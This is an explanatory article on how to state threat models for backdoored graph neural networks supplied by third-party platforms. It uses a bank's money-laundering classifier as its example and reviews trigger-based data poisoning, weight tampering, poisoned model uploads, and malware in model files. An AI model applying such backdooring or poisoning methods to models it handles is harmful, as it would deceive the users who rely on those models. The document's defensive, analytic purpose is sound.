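# Backdoors in graph models supplied by third-party platforms: how to state and judge the threat model

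## Graph models, backdoors and the parts of a threat model

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as bank transfers, molecules or social contacts. It computes a representation of each node by repeatedly combining it with the representations of neighbouring nodes, then predicts a label from the result. Training a GNN takes labelled data and computing power, so many organisations obtain a trained model from a platform, a service that trains, hosts or distributes models. The supplier is whoever trained the model or last altered it before delivery, and may be the platform or someone else. The user is the person or organisation that receives the model and relies on its predictions.

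A model that arrives this way may contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that produces an attacker's chosen output when a particular pattern, called the trigger, is present. Other outputs stay nearly unchanged. The label the attacker wants is called the target class. A threat model is a written statement of who could plant a backdoor, what they want, what they know and can access, and what the user can do about it.

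For example, a bank might obtain a GNN to label transaction graphs as licit or illicit. A money launderer wants the model to label illicit graphs as licit, so "licit" is the target class, and the trigger might be a small arrangement of transfers among accounts the launderer controls. Before using the model, the bank checks it on its own labelled graphs (an acceptance test).

### From images to graphs

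The idea comes from image recognition. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who sends the design of a neural network to an outside trainer and gets back the weights, the numbers set by training. The user accepts the model if its accuracy on held-back images reaches a threshold. Gu and his co-authors built a classifier of US street signs that mistook stop signs bearing a small sticker (the trigger) for speed-limit signs, but lost less than 1% of its accuracy on unaltered images. After retraining on Swedish signs, the model still performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the picture.

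They explain why this is possible by imagining two networks side by side. One does the real job, the other detects only the trigger, and a final layer lets the trigger detector override the classifier. The trainer cannot add a second network, because the user has fixed the design, but can look for weights that make the one permitted network do both jobs.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) credits BadNets as the first backdoor poisoning attack. In June 2020, two groups released papers on backdoors in graph models, each claiming to be the first. *Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who alters the weights of a pre-trained encoder, the part of a model that turns graphs into vectors for a later classifier. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, conference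 version 2021) describes an attacker who alters some of the training graphs. A survey, *Graph Neural Backdoor* (Yang, Li and Li, 2024), treats both as pioneering work. For a threat model, which paper came first matters much less than the difference in what the two attackers can alter.

### How a GNN computes

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. Each node $v$ has a neighbourhood $N(v)$, the set of nodes that share an edge with it, and usually a list of numbers $x_v$, called its features. In the bank's graphs, each node is a transaction, and an edge means that money flowed from one transaction to the other. The features might be the transaction's amount and date. Zhang and colleagues used only the number of edges at each node as its feature.

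Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write one round of neighbourhood aggregation, the $k$-th layer of the model, as

$$a_v^{(k)} = \text{AGGREGATE}^{(k)}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}^{(k)}\big(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\big),$$

where $h_v^{(0)} = x_v$. Each node collects its neighbours' current vectors, boils them down to one, and merges that with its own. Designs differ mainly in how they do the collecting. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) describes three common ones: the graph convolutional network takes a normalised sum, the graph attention network learns how much importance to give each neighbour, and the graph isomorphism network (GIN) takes a plain sum. GIN then passes the node's own vector plus that sum through a small trained network.

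One round is easy to do by hand if we leave out the trained network and give each node a single number. Suppose four transactions A, B, C and D are connected by the edges A–B, A–C, B–C and C–D.

| Node | Starting value | Neighbours | Own value plus neighbours' values | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | B, C | 1 + (2 + 0) | 3 |
| B | 2 | A, C | 2 + (1 + 0) | 3 |
| C | 0 | A, B, D | 0 + (1 + 2 + 4) | 7 |
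| D | 4 | C | 4 + 0 | 4 |

To label the whole graph, the model must pool the node vectors into one graph vector, a step called readout. *Edged Weisfeiler-Lehman Algorithm* (2025) lists maximum, mean and sum as the common choices. With the sum, this graph gets 3 + 3 + 7 + 4 = 17. Adding one edge between B and D raises B to 7, D to 6 and the sum to 23. In a real model the values are long vectors and the weights come from training, but a few extra edges still change the graph vector, and an attacker who controls the weights can decide what label the changed vector receives.

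In the second round, D's value becomes 4 + 7 = 11. The 7 comes from C and already includes the values of A and B, which are not directly connected to D. After $k$ rounds, a node's vector reflects everything within $k$ steps of it.

The choice of aggregator also limits which triggers can work. Xu and colleagues show that a sum can preserve the full collection of neighbours' values, while a mean keeps only their proportions and a maximum ignores repeats. If a node has neighbours with values 1 and 2, adding two more neighbours with the same values changes neither the mean nor the maximum. A change to the graph that leaves every vector unchanged cannot activate a backdoor, whatever the weights.

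### Whole graphs and single nodes

In graph classification, the model predicts one label for an entire graph from the graph vector. In node classification, it predicts a label for each node, usually within one large graph, from that node's own vector. Yang and colleagues add edge classification. Bitcoin data can be used for either graph or node classification. Zhang and colleagues turned 658 labelled transactions into 658 small graphs, averaging 11.5 nodes, each containing one transaction and those that exchanged bitcoin with it. Xi and colleagues kept one network of 5,664 transactions and labelled it node by node.

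This choice changes what a trigger can reach. A readout that sums over all nodes picks up a trigger anywhere in the small graph. In node classification with $K$ layers, a trigger affects only nodes within $K$ steps. Xi and colleagues therefore count the unlabelled nodes within that distance as the attack's victims and measure ordinary accuracy on the unlabelled nodes outside it. In this setup there is no separate clean graph (one without a trigger), only nodes beyond the trigger's range. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) describes existing graph backdoors as specific to one kind of task. An attack shown on nodes is therefore weak evidence about the bank in this example, which classifies whole graphs.

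### Backdoors, ordinary poisoning and adversarial examples

Poisoning means changing training data so that a model trained on it learns what the attacker wants. It is one way to plant a backdoor, but its older use was to degrade the whole model. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that standard performance measures usually reveal it, because overall accuracy falls. The bank's acceptance test would probably catch this kind of poisoning, but a backdoor is designed to leave standard performance measures unchanged.

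An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. Gu and colleagues liken such inputs to bugs in non-malicious models. A backdoor, unlike an adversarial example, requires someone to tamper with the model before it is used. This difference is dependable, and it means that a more trustworthy supplier lowers the risk of a backdoor but not of adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish the two by saying that adversarial examples need a different optimised change for every graph while a backdoor reuses one trigger, but this does not always hold, since Xi and colleagues tailor the trigger to each graph.

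NIST also states that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. This is right about test data in the sense that the trigger has to get into a graph somehow, but the training data requirement is too narrow for a model supplied already trained. Gu and colleagues allow the trainer to set the weights directly, and NIST itself describes backdoors that enter through the source code or the model's parameters.

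### The attacker's two goals and how to measure them

Let $f$ be the model an honest supplier would have delivered, $f_b$ the backdoored one, $\tau(G)$ the graph $G$ with the trigger put in, and $t$ the target class. The attacker wants, for every graph $G$ in the task,

$$f_b(\tau(G)) = t \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_b(G) = f(G).$$

This is Xi and colleagues' formulation in simpler notation. They write the encoder separately from the downstream classifier, which the user adds and trains. The backdoored model assigns triggered graphs to the target class and gives clean graphs the answer an untampered model would have given.

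Papers differ on how strict the clean-graph condition is. Xi and colleagues require the backdoored model to give the same answer as $f$ on each clean graph. Zhang and colleagues require only the same accuracy, which is weaker because two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of graphs if they misclassify different ones. Gu and colleagues require only that the model meet the user's accuracy threshold. A threat model should specify which condition it uses. The bank never holds $f$, so it can directly check only the threshold.

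Researchers, who do have both models, report two numbers. The clean accuracy drop is the untampered model's accuracy on $n$ clean test graphs with true labels $y_i$, minus the backdoored model's accuracy on the same graphs:

$$\text{CAD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[f(G_i)=y_i] \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[f_b(G_i)=y_i].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate is the share of triggered graphs that the backdoored model assigns to the target class, normally counted over the $m$ test graphs whose true label is something else:

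$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j:\,y_j\neq t}\mathbb{1}[f_b(\tau(G_j))=t].$$

Suppose the test set holds 110 licit and 110 illicit graphs. The untampered model classifies 165 of the 220 correctly and the backdoored model classifies 161 correctly, a drop of 1.8 percentage points. When the trigger is present, the backdoored model classifies 88 of the 110 illicit graphs as licit, an attack success rate of 80%.

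Published figures need careful reading. The success-rate formula printed by Zhang and colleagues divides by $n$, but they define the rate in words as a share of the $m$ triggered graphs. Their Bitcoin test set has the same 110–110 split, so dividing by $n$ would cap the rate at 50%. They report higher rates, so they evidently divided by $m$. A success rate also needs a baseline, because with two classes every mistake on an illicit graph counts as a success for the attacker. In the same experiments, an untampered model labelled 40% of the illicit graphs as licit without any trigger. The accuracy drop can be slightly negative, as it is for several attacks compared in *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, where the backdoored model scored a point higher than the clean one.

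### The fields of a threat model

NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The capabilities it lists are control of training data, model, test data and source code, limits on changing labels, and the ability to send queries. Gu and colleagues also specify the user and the user's check, and Yang and colleagues classify defenders by what they can see of the model. Together, these give eight fields. The right-hand column fills them in for one version of the bank's situation, but others are just as possible.

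| Field | What to write down | One version for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The user, the platform, the supplier and anyone else who can alter data or model | The bank, a platform, an outside developer, a launderer who pays the developer |
| Attacker's goal | The target class, the inputs that should reach it, the accuracy loss the attacker can afford | Triggered illicit graphs come out as licit; the model still passes the acceptance test |
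| Attacker's knowledge | What the attacker knows of the model, the data, the user's checks and any later training | Everything about the delivered model; nothing about the bank's test graphs |
| Access to training data | How much of the data the attacker can change, and whether that includes labels | All of it, labels included |
| Access to the model | None, part of it, all the weights, or the training code | All the weights, up to delivery |
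| Access to inputs in use | What the attacker can add to or change in the graphs the model will see | New transfers between the launderer's own accounts; no edits to the bank's records |
| User's access | Outputs only, or also weights, structure and training data | Outputs only |
| User's checks | The tests, the data behind them and the pass mark | Accuracy of at least 70% on 220 labelled graphs |

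The terms "black-box" (seeing only a model's outputs) and "white-box" (seeing its weights and structure too) cannot reliably fill several of these fields at once, partly because researchers use them inconsistently. NIST's black-box attacker has minimal knowledge of the system and may be able to query it. The black-box attacker in Yang and colleagues may also use some of the training samples. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) applies the term to an attacker who builds the attack on a substitute model and transfers it to an unseen target model. The attacker in Xi and colleagues has the encoder's weights but knows nothing of the downstream classifier, so neither term covers the whole system. The bank may also have black-box access to a model that its attacker knows completely, so the table lists the bank's access and the attacker's knowledge separately.

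*Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* also compares threat models across graph backdoor papers and presents its own as stricter than most, because its attacker cannot change training labels. An attack that succeeds under that limit needs less access, so it is relevant to more situations, including those where an outsider only contributes data. The limit would be a poor assumption for a bank that suspects its supplier, because a supplier who assembled the training set could have changed the labels as easily as the graphs.

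## Who supplies the model and who could tamper with it

A bank can get a GNN "from a platform" in several ways. The platform may train the model on the bank's own records, pass on a file that an outside developer uploaded, or keep the model on its own servers and send the bank only labels. Who can tamper with the model and what the bank can inspect depend on the supply arrangement, so the first step in a threat model is to name it.

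### Four supply arrangements

*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a survey mainly about image classifiers, describes three situations in which a backdoor can reach a user.

With third-party data, the user trains a model on a dataset obtained from someone else. The attacker can alter the dataset but not the training, the model or anything that happens afterwards. The user controls all of those and can also clean the data. The bank would be in this position if it bought labelled transaction graphs and trained the GNN in-house. It would then be its own model supplier, but the model could still have a backdoor that came from the data.

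In third-party training, as in BadNets, the user sends a dataset, a model structure and a training schedule to a platform such as Google Cloud, which returns the trained model. A malicious platform can change the data and the schedule during training. Li and colleagues assume that the platform cannot change the structure, because the user would notice. The user cannot control the training but can modify the returned model, for instance by training it further on a small clean dataset.

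With a third-party model, the attacker controls the data, training, structure and weights, and supplies the finished model. Li and colleagues include both models that the user downloads as a file and models that the user can only query through an application programming interface (API). They note that a user who has only the API cannot modify the model. A bank that has the file can inspect the weights, retrain them and run as many private tests as it likes, none of which is possible with the API alone, so the table below lists file and API delivery separately.

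In each row, the attacker is whoever provides the data, runs the training, uploads the file or hosts the model. Li and colleagues' own table covers only what each side can control. The columns on what each side can see follow from who holds the data, the weights and the running service.

| Arrangement | Attacker can change | Attacker can see | User can change | User can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
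| Third-party data | The dataset, before the user trains on it | The dataset, but not the user's training settings or finished model | Data, training, model and inputs | Everything except how the data came about |
| Third-party training | The data and schedule during training, and so the weights; the structure only if the user does not check it | The user's data, the structure and the finished weights | The returned weights; the inputs | Its own original data and the returned model, but not the training run |
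| Downloaded model | Data, training, structure and weights, up to delivery | Everything about the model up to delivery, but not the user's graphs or later training | The weights; the inputs | Weights and structure; training data only if the supplier shares them |
| Hosted model | The whole model at any time, and how the service handles each graph | The model and every graph the user submits | The graphs before submission; what it does with the answers | Outputs only |

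Real cases can combine rows. In the previous section's bank example, the bank sees only outputs, as with a hosted model, but the attacker is an outside developer whose access ended at delivery. This is possible if the developer handed the model to an honest platform, which now hosts it.

Li and colleagues observe that the attacker's control grows from third-party data to third-party training to third-party models, while the user's control shrinks. Someone who supplies the whole model can therefore also carry out an attack that needs only access to the data. If a paper shows that changing 5% of the training graphs is enough to plant a backdoor, the finding also matters to a bank that downloads its model, because whoever trained that model could have changed 5% of the graphs. But an attack that requires setting the weights by hand is no threat to a bank that trains its own model on bought data.

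This ordering works for control over the model but not for knowledge of the bank's data. A cloud trainer receives the bank's records and could design a trigger that looks ordinary among them. A developer who uploads a model for anyone to download may have set every weight and still know nothing about the bank's transactions. Someone who copies the "attacker's knowledge" field of a threat model from a paper about another arrangement can easily misstate what the attacker knows.

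The assumption that a cloud trainer cannot change the model's structure depends on the user comparing the returned structure with the one they sent. NIST describes architectural backdoors, in which the attacker alters a model's structure during training, and gives cloud training as a case where they apply. If the bank never checks the returned model's structure, the trainer can add the separate trigger detector that the fixed design in BadNets ruled out.

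Another of Li and colleagues' assumptions fails for hosted models, namely that the attacker does not control the inference pipeline (the steps that lead from an input to a prediction). They make this assumption in all three situations, and it holds for a downloaded model, which the bank runs itself. With a hosted model, the bank controls only what happens before a graph leaves its premises, so the host could swap the model after the acceptance test or treat some customers' graphs differently.

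If the host itself is malicious, it hardly needs a backdoor, because it can return "licit" for any graph it chooses. A backdoor is most useful to someone who will lose control of the model before the bank uses it, such as an outside developer, or an employee of the host who can alter the model file but not the answers sent to the bank.

### The attack model of Sheng and colleagues

Published threat models are not always clear about which arrangement they cover. In *Backdoor Attack of Graph Neural Networks Based on Subgraph Trigger*, Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2021) apply the platform setting to graph classification, which is the bank's task. Their attacker puts a small subgraph into some training graphs and relabels those graphs as the target class.

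The paper states its attack model in a single paragraph. A third-party platform supplies the model, and users input their data to obtain services. The paper concludes from this that "the attacker can operate the training and test data". The attacker does not tamper with the model's structure or parameters, and has the usual two goals of a backdoor attack.

The "therefore" does not follow, because obtaining a model from a platform does not by itself give anyone the power to alter training data. Whether an attacker has that power depends on who trains the model and on whose data, and Sheng and colleagues describe this in two ways. In the introduction, service providers train models and upload them to platforms, where users find them ready-made. In the discussion of earlier work, users train models that a platform provides, using their own data. The attack-model paragraph fits both descriptions.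 It also fits a hosted model, since "input their data to obtain services" could mean only sending graphs to be classified.

If providers upload trained models, the training data belong to the provider, and only the provider or someone who supplied it with data could alter them. The bank's own labelled graphs played no part in training, so the bank can use them for an acceptance test the attacker has never seen. If the bank instead trains a platform's model on its own records, an attacker who alters the training data must work at the platform, break into it, or be someone whose activity appears in the bank's records. The bank still has the original records and could train a second model on them elsewhere.

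Two other remarks by Sheng and colleagues make the setting harder to determine. They write that the attacker attacks "a clean model", but changing training data cannot affect a model that has finished training, so some training must come after the attack. They also liken their attack model to those of Zhang and colleagues and Xi and colleagues, although Xi and colleagues' attacker alters an encoder's weights and Sheng and colleagues' does not.

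Sheng and colleagues' experiments are clearer than their description, and they test the third-party data arrangement even though the paper motivates the attack with platforms. They split each dataset into training and test graphs, put triggers into 5% of the training graphs and all of the test graphs, and trained the models on the altered training set. The experiments involve no platform, upload or second round of training. Yang and colleagues appear to read the attack the same way, because their survey lists it as needing access to samples but not to the model or the training objective.

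By Li and colleagues' ordering, the result still applies to a supplier, who could do the same and more, but the bank cannot learn from it how much more. A threat model can reasonably cite Sheng and colleagues for the claim that a malicious supplier can plant a backdoor. If it also assumes, as they do, that the attacker changes only 5% of the graphs and never touches the weights, it understates what a supplier could do for no good reason.

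### Platform, uploader, data contributor or intruder

Sheng and colleagues refer to "the attacker" without saying who that is. At least four candidates fit their setting, and each has different powers under the two descriptions they give.

| Attacker | If providers upload trained models | If users train a platform's model on their own data |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Can alter or replace any uploaded model | Holds the user's data and runs the training, so can alter both |
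| Uploader | Controls data, labels, training and weights until upload | Controls the starting model but not the user's data |
| Data contributor | Can affect only the graphs that the provider takes from them | Can affect only the records that the user takes from them |
| Intruder | Whatever the stolen account or server allows, perhaps after upload | Whatever the stolen account or server allows, including stored data or the finished model |

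Sheng and colleagues may give their attacker more access and control than a data contributor would have. Their attacker changes the labels of the altered graphs and bases the trigger on the average size and density of graphs in the target class, which requires seeing labelled examples. A money launderer can create transactions, and some of these will probably end up in someone's training data, but the launderer does not usually decide whether an investigator marks them as licit. NIST calls an attack without control over labels "clean-label" and considers it realistic where labelling happens outside the training process, giving malware samples as an example. Transaction data are similar, unless the launderer has help from whoever does the labelling.

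A company that labels transactions for the bank is easy to overlook, but it could change the labels even if it couldn't alter the graphs. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, and publishes the definitions on its D3FEND site. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Supply Chain Compromise* covers hardware, software, models and data, including the data's annotations.

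The MITRE D3FEND catalogue has names for the other cases. *Publish Poisoned Datasets* covers a contributor who tampers with data and publishes it. *Publish Poisoned Models* covers an uploader who offers either a new model or an altered copy of a well-known one, so a familiar name is weak evidence of who supplied the file. *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* covers an uploader who publishes something legitimate, waits until people have adopted it, and then releases a malicious update. Users tend to examine a model most closely when they first consider it, so the bank's threat model should state whether the bank repeats its acceptance test for every new version.

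An intruder can replace an honest uploader's model with a malicious one. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial site that reproduces ATLAS records, describes many badly configured registries that allowed outsiders to write to them. Companies automatically fetch software packages from these registries. An outsider could have replaced a package with one that had the same name and version label but contained a manipulated model. The record presents this as a possible result of the open access, not as an attack that took place.

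A second case, described in PromptRiskDB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, was an exercise by a security researcher. The researcher owned an account on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models, and other people had uploaded their models to that account. As its owner, the researcher could read and alter any of these models, and added malicious code to one before putting it back for its users to download.

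In both cases the supplier, meaning whoever last altered the model, is not the person named on it. The bank therefore has to ask two questions, whether it trusts the developer and whether the file it received is the one the developer released. A digital signature can help with the second question but not the first, because a dishonest developer can sign a backdoored model.

### What practitioners report about access

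In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) compared the access that research papers assume attackers have with the access that companies allow. They ran an anonymous 43-question online survey from April to July 2023. They used personal contacts, social media and online communities to recruit people who worked with AI, and did not pay them.

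In all, 271 people took part and 201 of them answered every question. About half (51.7%) had models in production. A third worked for companies with fewer than 50 employees, and 28.4% for companies with more than 1,000. Only 4.8%, or about 13 people, worked in finance and insurance.

The researchers asked which parts of an AI project third parties could access: the training data, model parameters, inputs and outputs. These were the most common combinations.

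| What third parties can access | Share of the 271 respondents |
|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | 32.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% |
| Queries only | 7.4% |
| Training data, queries and outputs, but not the model | 2.6% |
| Model, queries and outputs, but not the training data | 1.8% |
| Everything | 1.8% |
| Incomplete answers | 25.1% |

The incomplete answers lower the other percentages. Among the roughly 203 people who answered all four questions, about 44% allowed queries and outputs, a third allowed nothing, and 2.5% (five people) allowed everything.

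Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often assumes attackers have more access than they do in practice, and their figures support this for outside attackers. Only 6.6% of respondents said that third parties could access their training data, and only 4.7% said that third parties could access both training data and inputs, which an outsider would need to plant a backdoor and then use it. In a review they drew on, 20 of the 32 backdoor papers assumed that the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data, compared with 5% in Sheng and colleagues' work.

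We can learn very little about malicious suppliers from these figures, because the questions were about access that a company grants, and a supplier does not need the bank to grant any. After downloading its model from an attacker, the bank could truthfully answer that no third party has access to its model, data, inputs or outputs. It would then be among the 25.1% who allow no access, which sounds like the safest group. Nor do the 1.8% who allow access to everything show that attackers with full control are rare, because every developer has full control of a model before handing it over.

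Insiders are largely missing from the figures too. Grosse and colleagues count access by employees and clients as access within a company, separate from access by third parties. A dishonest employee at the platform would therefore not count as a third party, whatever that employee could change.

They also asked a question much closer to the bank's problem, which was whether respondents used pre-trained models from third parties. 48.1% said they used such models and fine-tuned them (trained them further on their own data), while only 24.3% said they used none. Grosse and colleagues point out that an attacker who tampers with a model before others adopt it doesn't need access to the adopters' training data.

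About ten times as many respondents fine-tuned someone else's model as gave outsiders access to both training data and inputs. These figures measure opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks, but they suggest that a threat model for a supplied GNN should focus more on the supplier than on outsiders with access to the bank's systems.

Data contributors also have more opportunity to tamper than one would expect from the 6.6%, because companies that keep their training data closed may still have collected it from public places. Among respondents with inaccessible training data, 47.1% used no public data, but 10% took more than three quarters of their data from public sources. Grosse and colleagues estimate that an attack requiring 5% of the training data could affect about 40% of the models in their sample. This is an upper limit, because they assume an attacker could alter any public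 data. Altering public data is a plausible attack on models trained on transaction graphs from a public blockchain, where launderers create some of the records by moving money.

The survey by Grosse and colleagues gives the bank good evidence that using third-party models is common, but poor evidence of how often banks use third-party GNNs. Its questionnaire contained nothing specific to graph models. The researchers put the margin of error at around 6 percentage points, but that calculation suits a random sample, and their respondents were volunteers who saw an invitation. Answers about access are self-reported, and the researchers warn that they cover only channels the practitioners knew about.

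An earlier survey of 139 practitioners by many of the same researchers, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), found some actual cases of poisoning and of evasion (the use of adversarial examples). Respondents seemed to worry more about ordinary security problems such as access control and stolen computing resources. Self-reports are particularly weak evidence about backdoors, because someone whose model contains a working backdoor usually won't have noticed it.

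### How graph models reach their users

The evidence is thinner for GNNs. Yang and colleagues, in the January 2025 version of their survey, write that GNN owners often hand training to cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, or take pre-trained models from public repositories, such as Hugging Face and Model Zoo, and may also gather training data from the internet. Third-party training, downloaded models and third-party data are therefore all plausible for GNNs. But Yang and colleagues give no counts, so a threat model should not cite the survey as evidence that most GNNs come from a public repository.

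They also count outsourced training by a malicious developer and the release of a backdoored model on an open platform as white-box attacks, a term they use to include full access to the training process. This threat model suits a bank that suspects its supplier better than that of Sheng and colleagues, whose attacker acts only through the data.

Developers pre-train graph foundation models on broad data so that others can adapt them to many tasks without training a model from scratch. These models therefore fit the downloaded and hosted arrangements especially well. NIST says that different organisations often collect the data for generative models such as chatbots, train them, deploy them and build applications on them, and that the developer either releases the weights or offers access through an API. The developer of a graph foundation model has the same two options. NIST also notes that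 a weakness in one foundation model can affect many applications, which makes it a more rewarding target than a model trained for a single bank.

A model adapted after download also has more than one supplier. MITRE D3FEND's *Model* describes a common case in which an organisation downloads an open model and tunes it on a smaller private dataset. If the bank downloads a pre-trained encoder and trains a downstream classifier on its own labelled graphs, an outsider has supplied the encoder and the bank has supplied the classifier.

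Xi and colleagues describe an attacker in this position, who controls only the encoder. The bank's labels might not exist yet when the encoder goes online. The threat model here should list each part of the model, who trained it, and whether the bank changes it afterwards.

If a bank cannot find out how its vendor obtained a model, it cannot tell whether the vendor trained the model from scratch or fine-tuned one it had downloaded. The bank should ask the vendor where each part came from and, if it gets no answer for a part, assume that an unknown developer had full control of that part.

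### Malicious code and learned backdoors

Reports of "malicious models" on public sites mostly describe something other than backdoors planted by suppliers. MITRE D3FEND's *Manipulate AI Model* distinguishes changes to a model's weights, changes to its structure, and malware that can run when someone loads the model.

Malware exploits the way people store models. MITRE D3FEND's *Embed Malware* explains that some model files contain instructions as well as weights, and that formats such as Python's pickle can execute code when a program opens them. If the bank loads a file containing malware, an attacker may gain control of the computer at that moment, without needing a transaction graph or a trigger in the data. The model may still label graphs correctly, so an acceptance test would not reveal the problem, but a scanner that looks for suspicious instructions might.

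A backdoor can be in the model's weights alone, without any added code. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison AI Model* covers attackers who edit the weights, train the model on poisoned data, or otherwise interfere with its training. The bank receives a file containing the kind of numbers it expected, and its software processes them correctly. A file format that cannot execute code protects the bank's computers from malware but does not remove this kind of backdoor.

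Changes to the model's structure lie in between. MITRE D3FEND's *Modify AI Model Architecture* covers an attacker adding a separate network to the model's computation graph. This graph is the sequence of calculations that turns an input into an output, and is unrelated to the transaction graphs. The backdoor then sits in extra calculation steps, which someone who knows the expected structure can find.

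NIST uses the term "model poisoning" inconsistently. It defines it as control over a model's parameters, but in discussing supply chains it describes suppliers who poison models "with malicious code". The bank should therefore check what an author means by the term before using an incident as evidence, because tampered parameters and malicious code require different protections.

The clearest documented case of tampering on a public model site involved malware. According to PromptRiskDB, researchers at the security company ReversingLabs identified models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code in February 2025. The code opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider run commands on the victim's computer. The researcher who altered other people's models in the Hugging Face exercise also added code, without retraining anything.

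These cases are still relevant to the bank because they show that attackers do publish harmful models where people look for useful ones, and that someone with the wrong permissions can replace a model without its users noticing. An attacker in the same position could upload altered weights instead, though there is no evidence that anybody did so in either case. PromptRiskDB likewise lists embedded malware as "realized", but its *Poison AI Model* entry lists the manipulation of weights only as "demonstrated".

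NIST lists three real poisoning attacks. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within 24 hours of its release. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. In the third case, someone submitted many similar samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service for identifying malware, so that it would misclassify them. All three systems kept learning from new data after release, and the attackers were outsiders who contributed some of that data. None of the attacks targeted a graph model or came from a supplier.

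NIST remarks that poisoning is hard to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs control over the training process. This is a good reason to doubt attacks by outsiders, but it doesn't apply to a supplier, who already has that control.

The experiments therefore justify listing a learned backdoor in a supplied GNN as feasible in a threat model, but the Hugging Face malware and NIST's three cases should not be presented as examples of one. None of these cases involves a graph model, but this is only weak evidence that such backdoors are rare, because they are harder to notice. A reverse shell makes a network connection that security staff can detect, whereas a backdoor in the bank's model would cause it to label an illicit graph "licit", which looks the same as the mistakes that an untampered model already makes.

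## What an attacker can do with access to the training data

An attacker who can alter some of the training graphs can plant a backdoor without modifying the model directly. The backdoor enters the model when someone, possibly the bank itself, trains it on those graphs in the normal way.

### How training ties the trigger to the label

Suppose the attacker takes a few illicit graphs from the training set, puts the same small subgraph into each and changes their labels to "licit". The trainer then looks for the weights $w$ that minimise the average loss over the whole set:

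$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i \in C} \ell\big(f_w(G_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{j \in P} \ell\big(f_w(\tau(G_j)),\, t\big)\Big].$$

Here $C$ is the set of clean graphs, $P$ is the set of altered ones, and $N$ is the total number of graphs. The loss $\ell$ is large when the model gives the recorded label a low probability. As before, $\tau$ inserts the trigger and $t$ is the target class. The training software treats both sums alike and adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss.

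A toy model with two weights can learn a backdoor. It gives each graph the score $s = ax + bz$ and calls the graph licit if the score is positive. Here $x$ is $+1$ for a graph that looks licit and $-1$ for one that looks illicit, while $z$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. Training on clean graphs makes $a$ positive. An altered graph looks illicit and contains the trigger but has the label "licit", so the model matches that label only if $-a + b > 0$. Training therefore raises $b$ above $a$, and the model then classifies any illicit-looking graph with the trigger as licit. On clean graphs $z$ is 0, so $b$ has no effect.

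A real GNN has no ready-made $z$ and must learn to recognise the trigger from sums over neighbours. This is easier if the trigger looks unusual. Zhang and colleagues had more success with purely random subgraphs than with ones that imitate natural networks. Success also dipped when the trigger's density (the share of node pairs joined by an edge) equalled that of the surrounding graphs. The trigger need not be identical every time. When they generated a new random subgraph of the same size and density for each graph, success on their Twitter data was 81%, compared with 82% for a fixed one.

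The attacker needs write access to some graphs before training and, in the usual version of the attack, to their labels. The attacker does not need to know the model's structure, weights or training settings.

### Zhang and colleagues' experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested this on three datasets: the Bitcoin graphs described earlier, Twitter and COLLAB. Each Twitter graph consists of a user, their followers and the accounts they follow, and the model classifies the user as fake or genuine. COLLAB contains researchers' collaboration networks, each labeled with one of three fields of physics. The target class was "licit" for Bitcoin and "genuine" for Twitter, so a successful attack evaded detection.

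They trained on about two thirds of each dataset. By default, they altered 5% of the training graphs, using a trigger with 20% as many nodes as the average graph. They inserted the trigger by picking nodes at random and replacing the connections among them with the trigger's. The GNN was a GIN unless stated otherwise.

They also measured the results without poisoning, without the trigger, and without either. The graph counts and trigger sizes below follow from their settings. Each percentage is the share of test graphs from other classes that the model assigned to the target class.

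| | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training graphs | 438 | 987 | 3,321 |
| Altered graphs (5%) | about 22 | about 49 | about 166 |
| Nodes in the trigger | 3 | 13 | 15 |
| Untampered model, no trigger | 40% | 19% | 25% |
| Untampered model, trigger present | 51% | 24% | 52% |
| Backdoored model, no trigger | 45% | 28% | 37% |
| Backdoored model, trigger present | 78% | 82% | 75% |

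Clean accuracy fell by two or three percentage points on each dataset. With a larger trigger on Twitter (19 nodes, or 30% of the average graph size), the attack success rate reached 90% and clean accuracy fell by three points.

Zhang and colleagues altered only 22 of the 438 Bitcoin graphs. They chose these at random from all classes, so about half would already have had the target label, and changing about 11 labels was enough to plant the backdoor.

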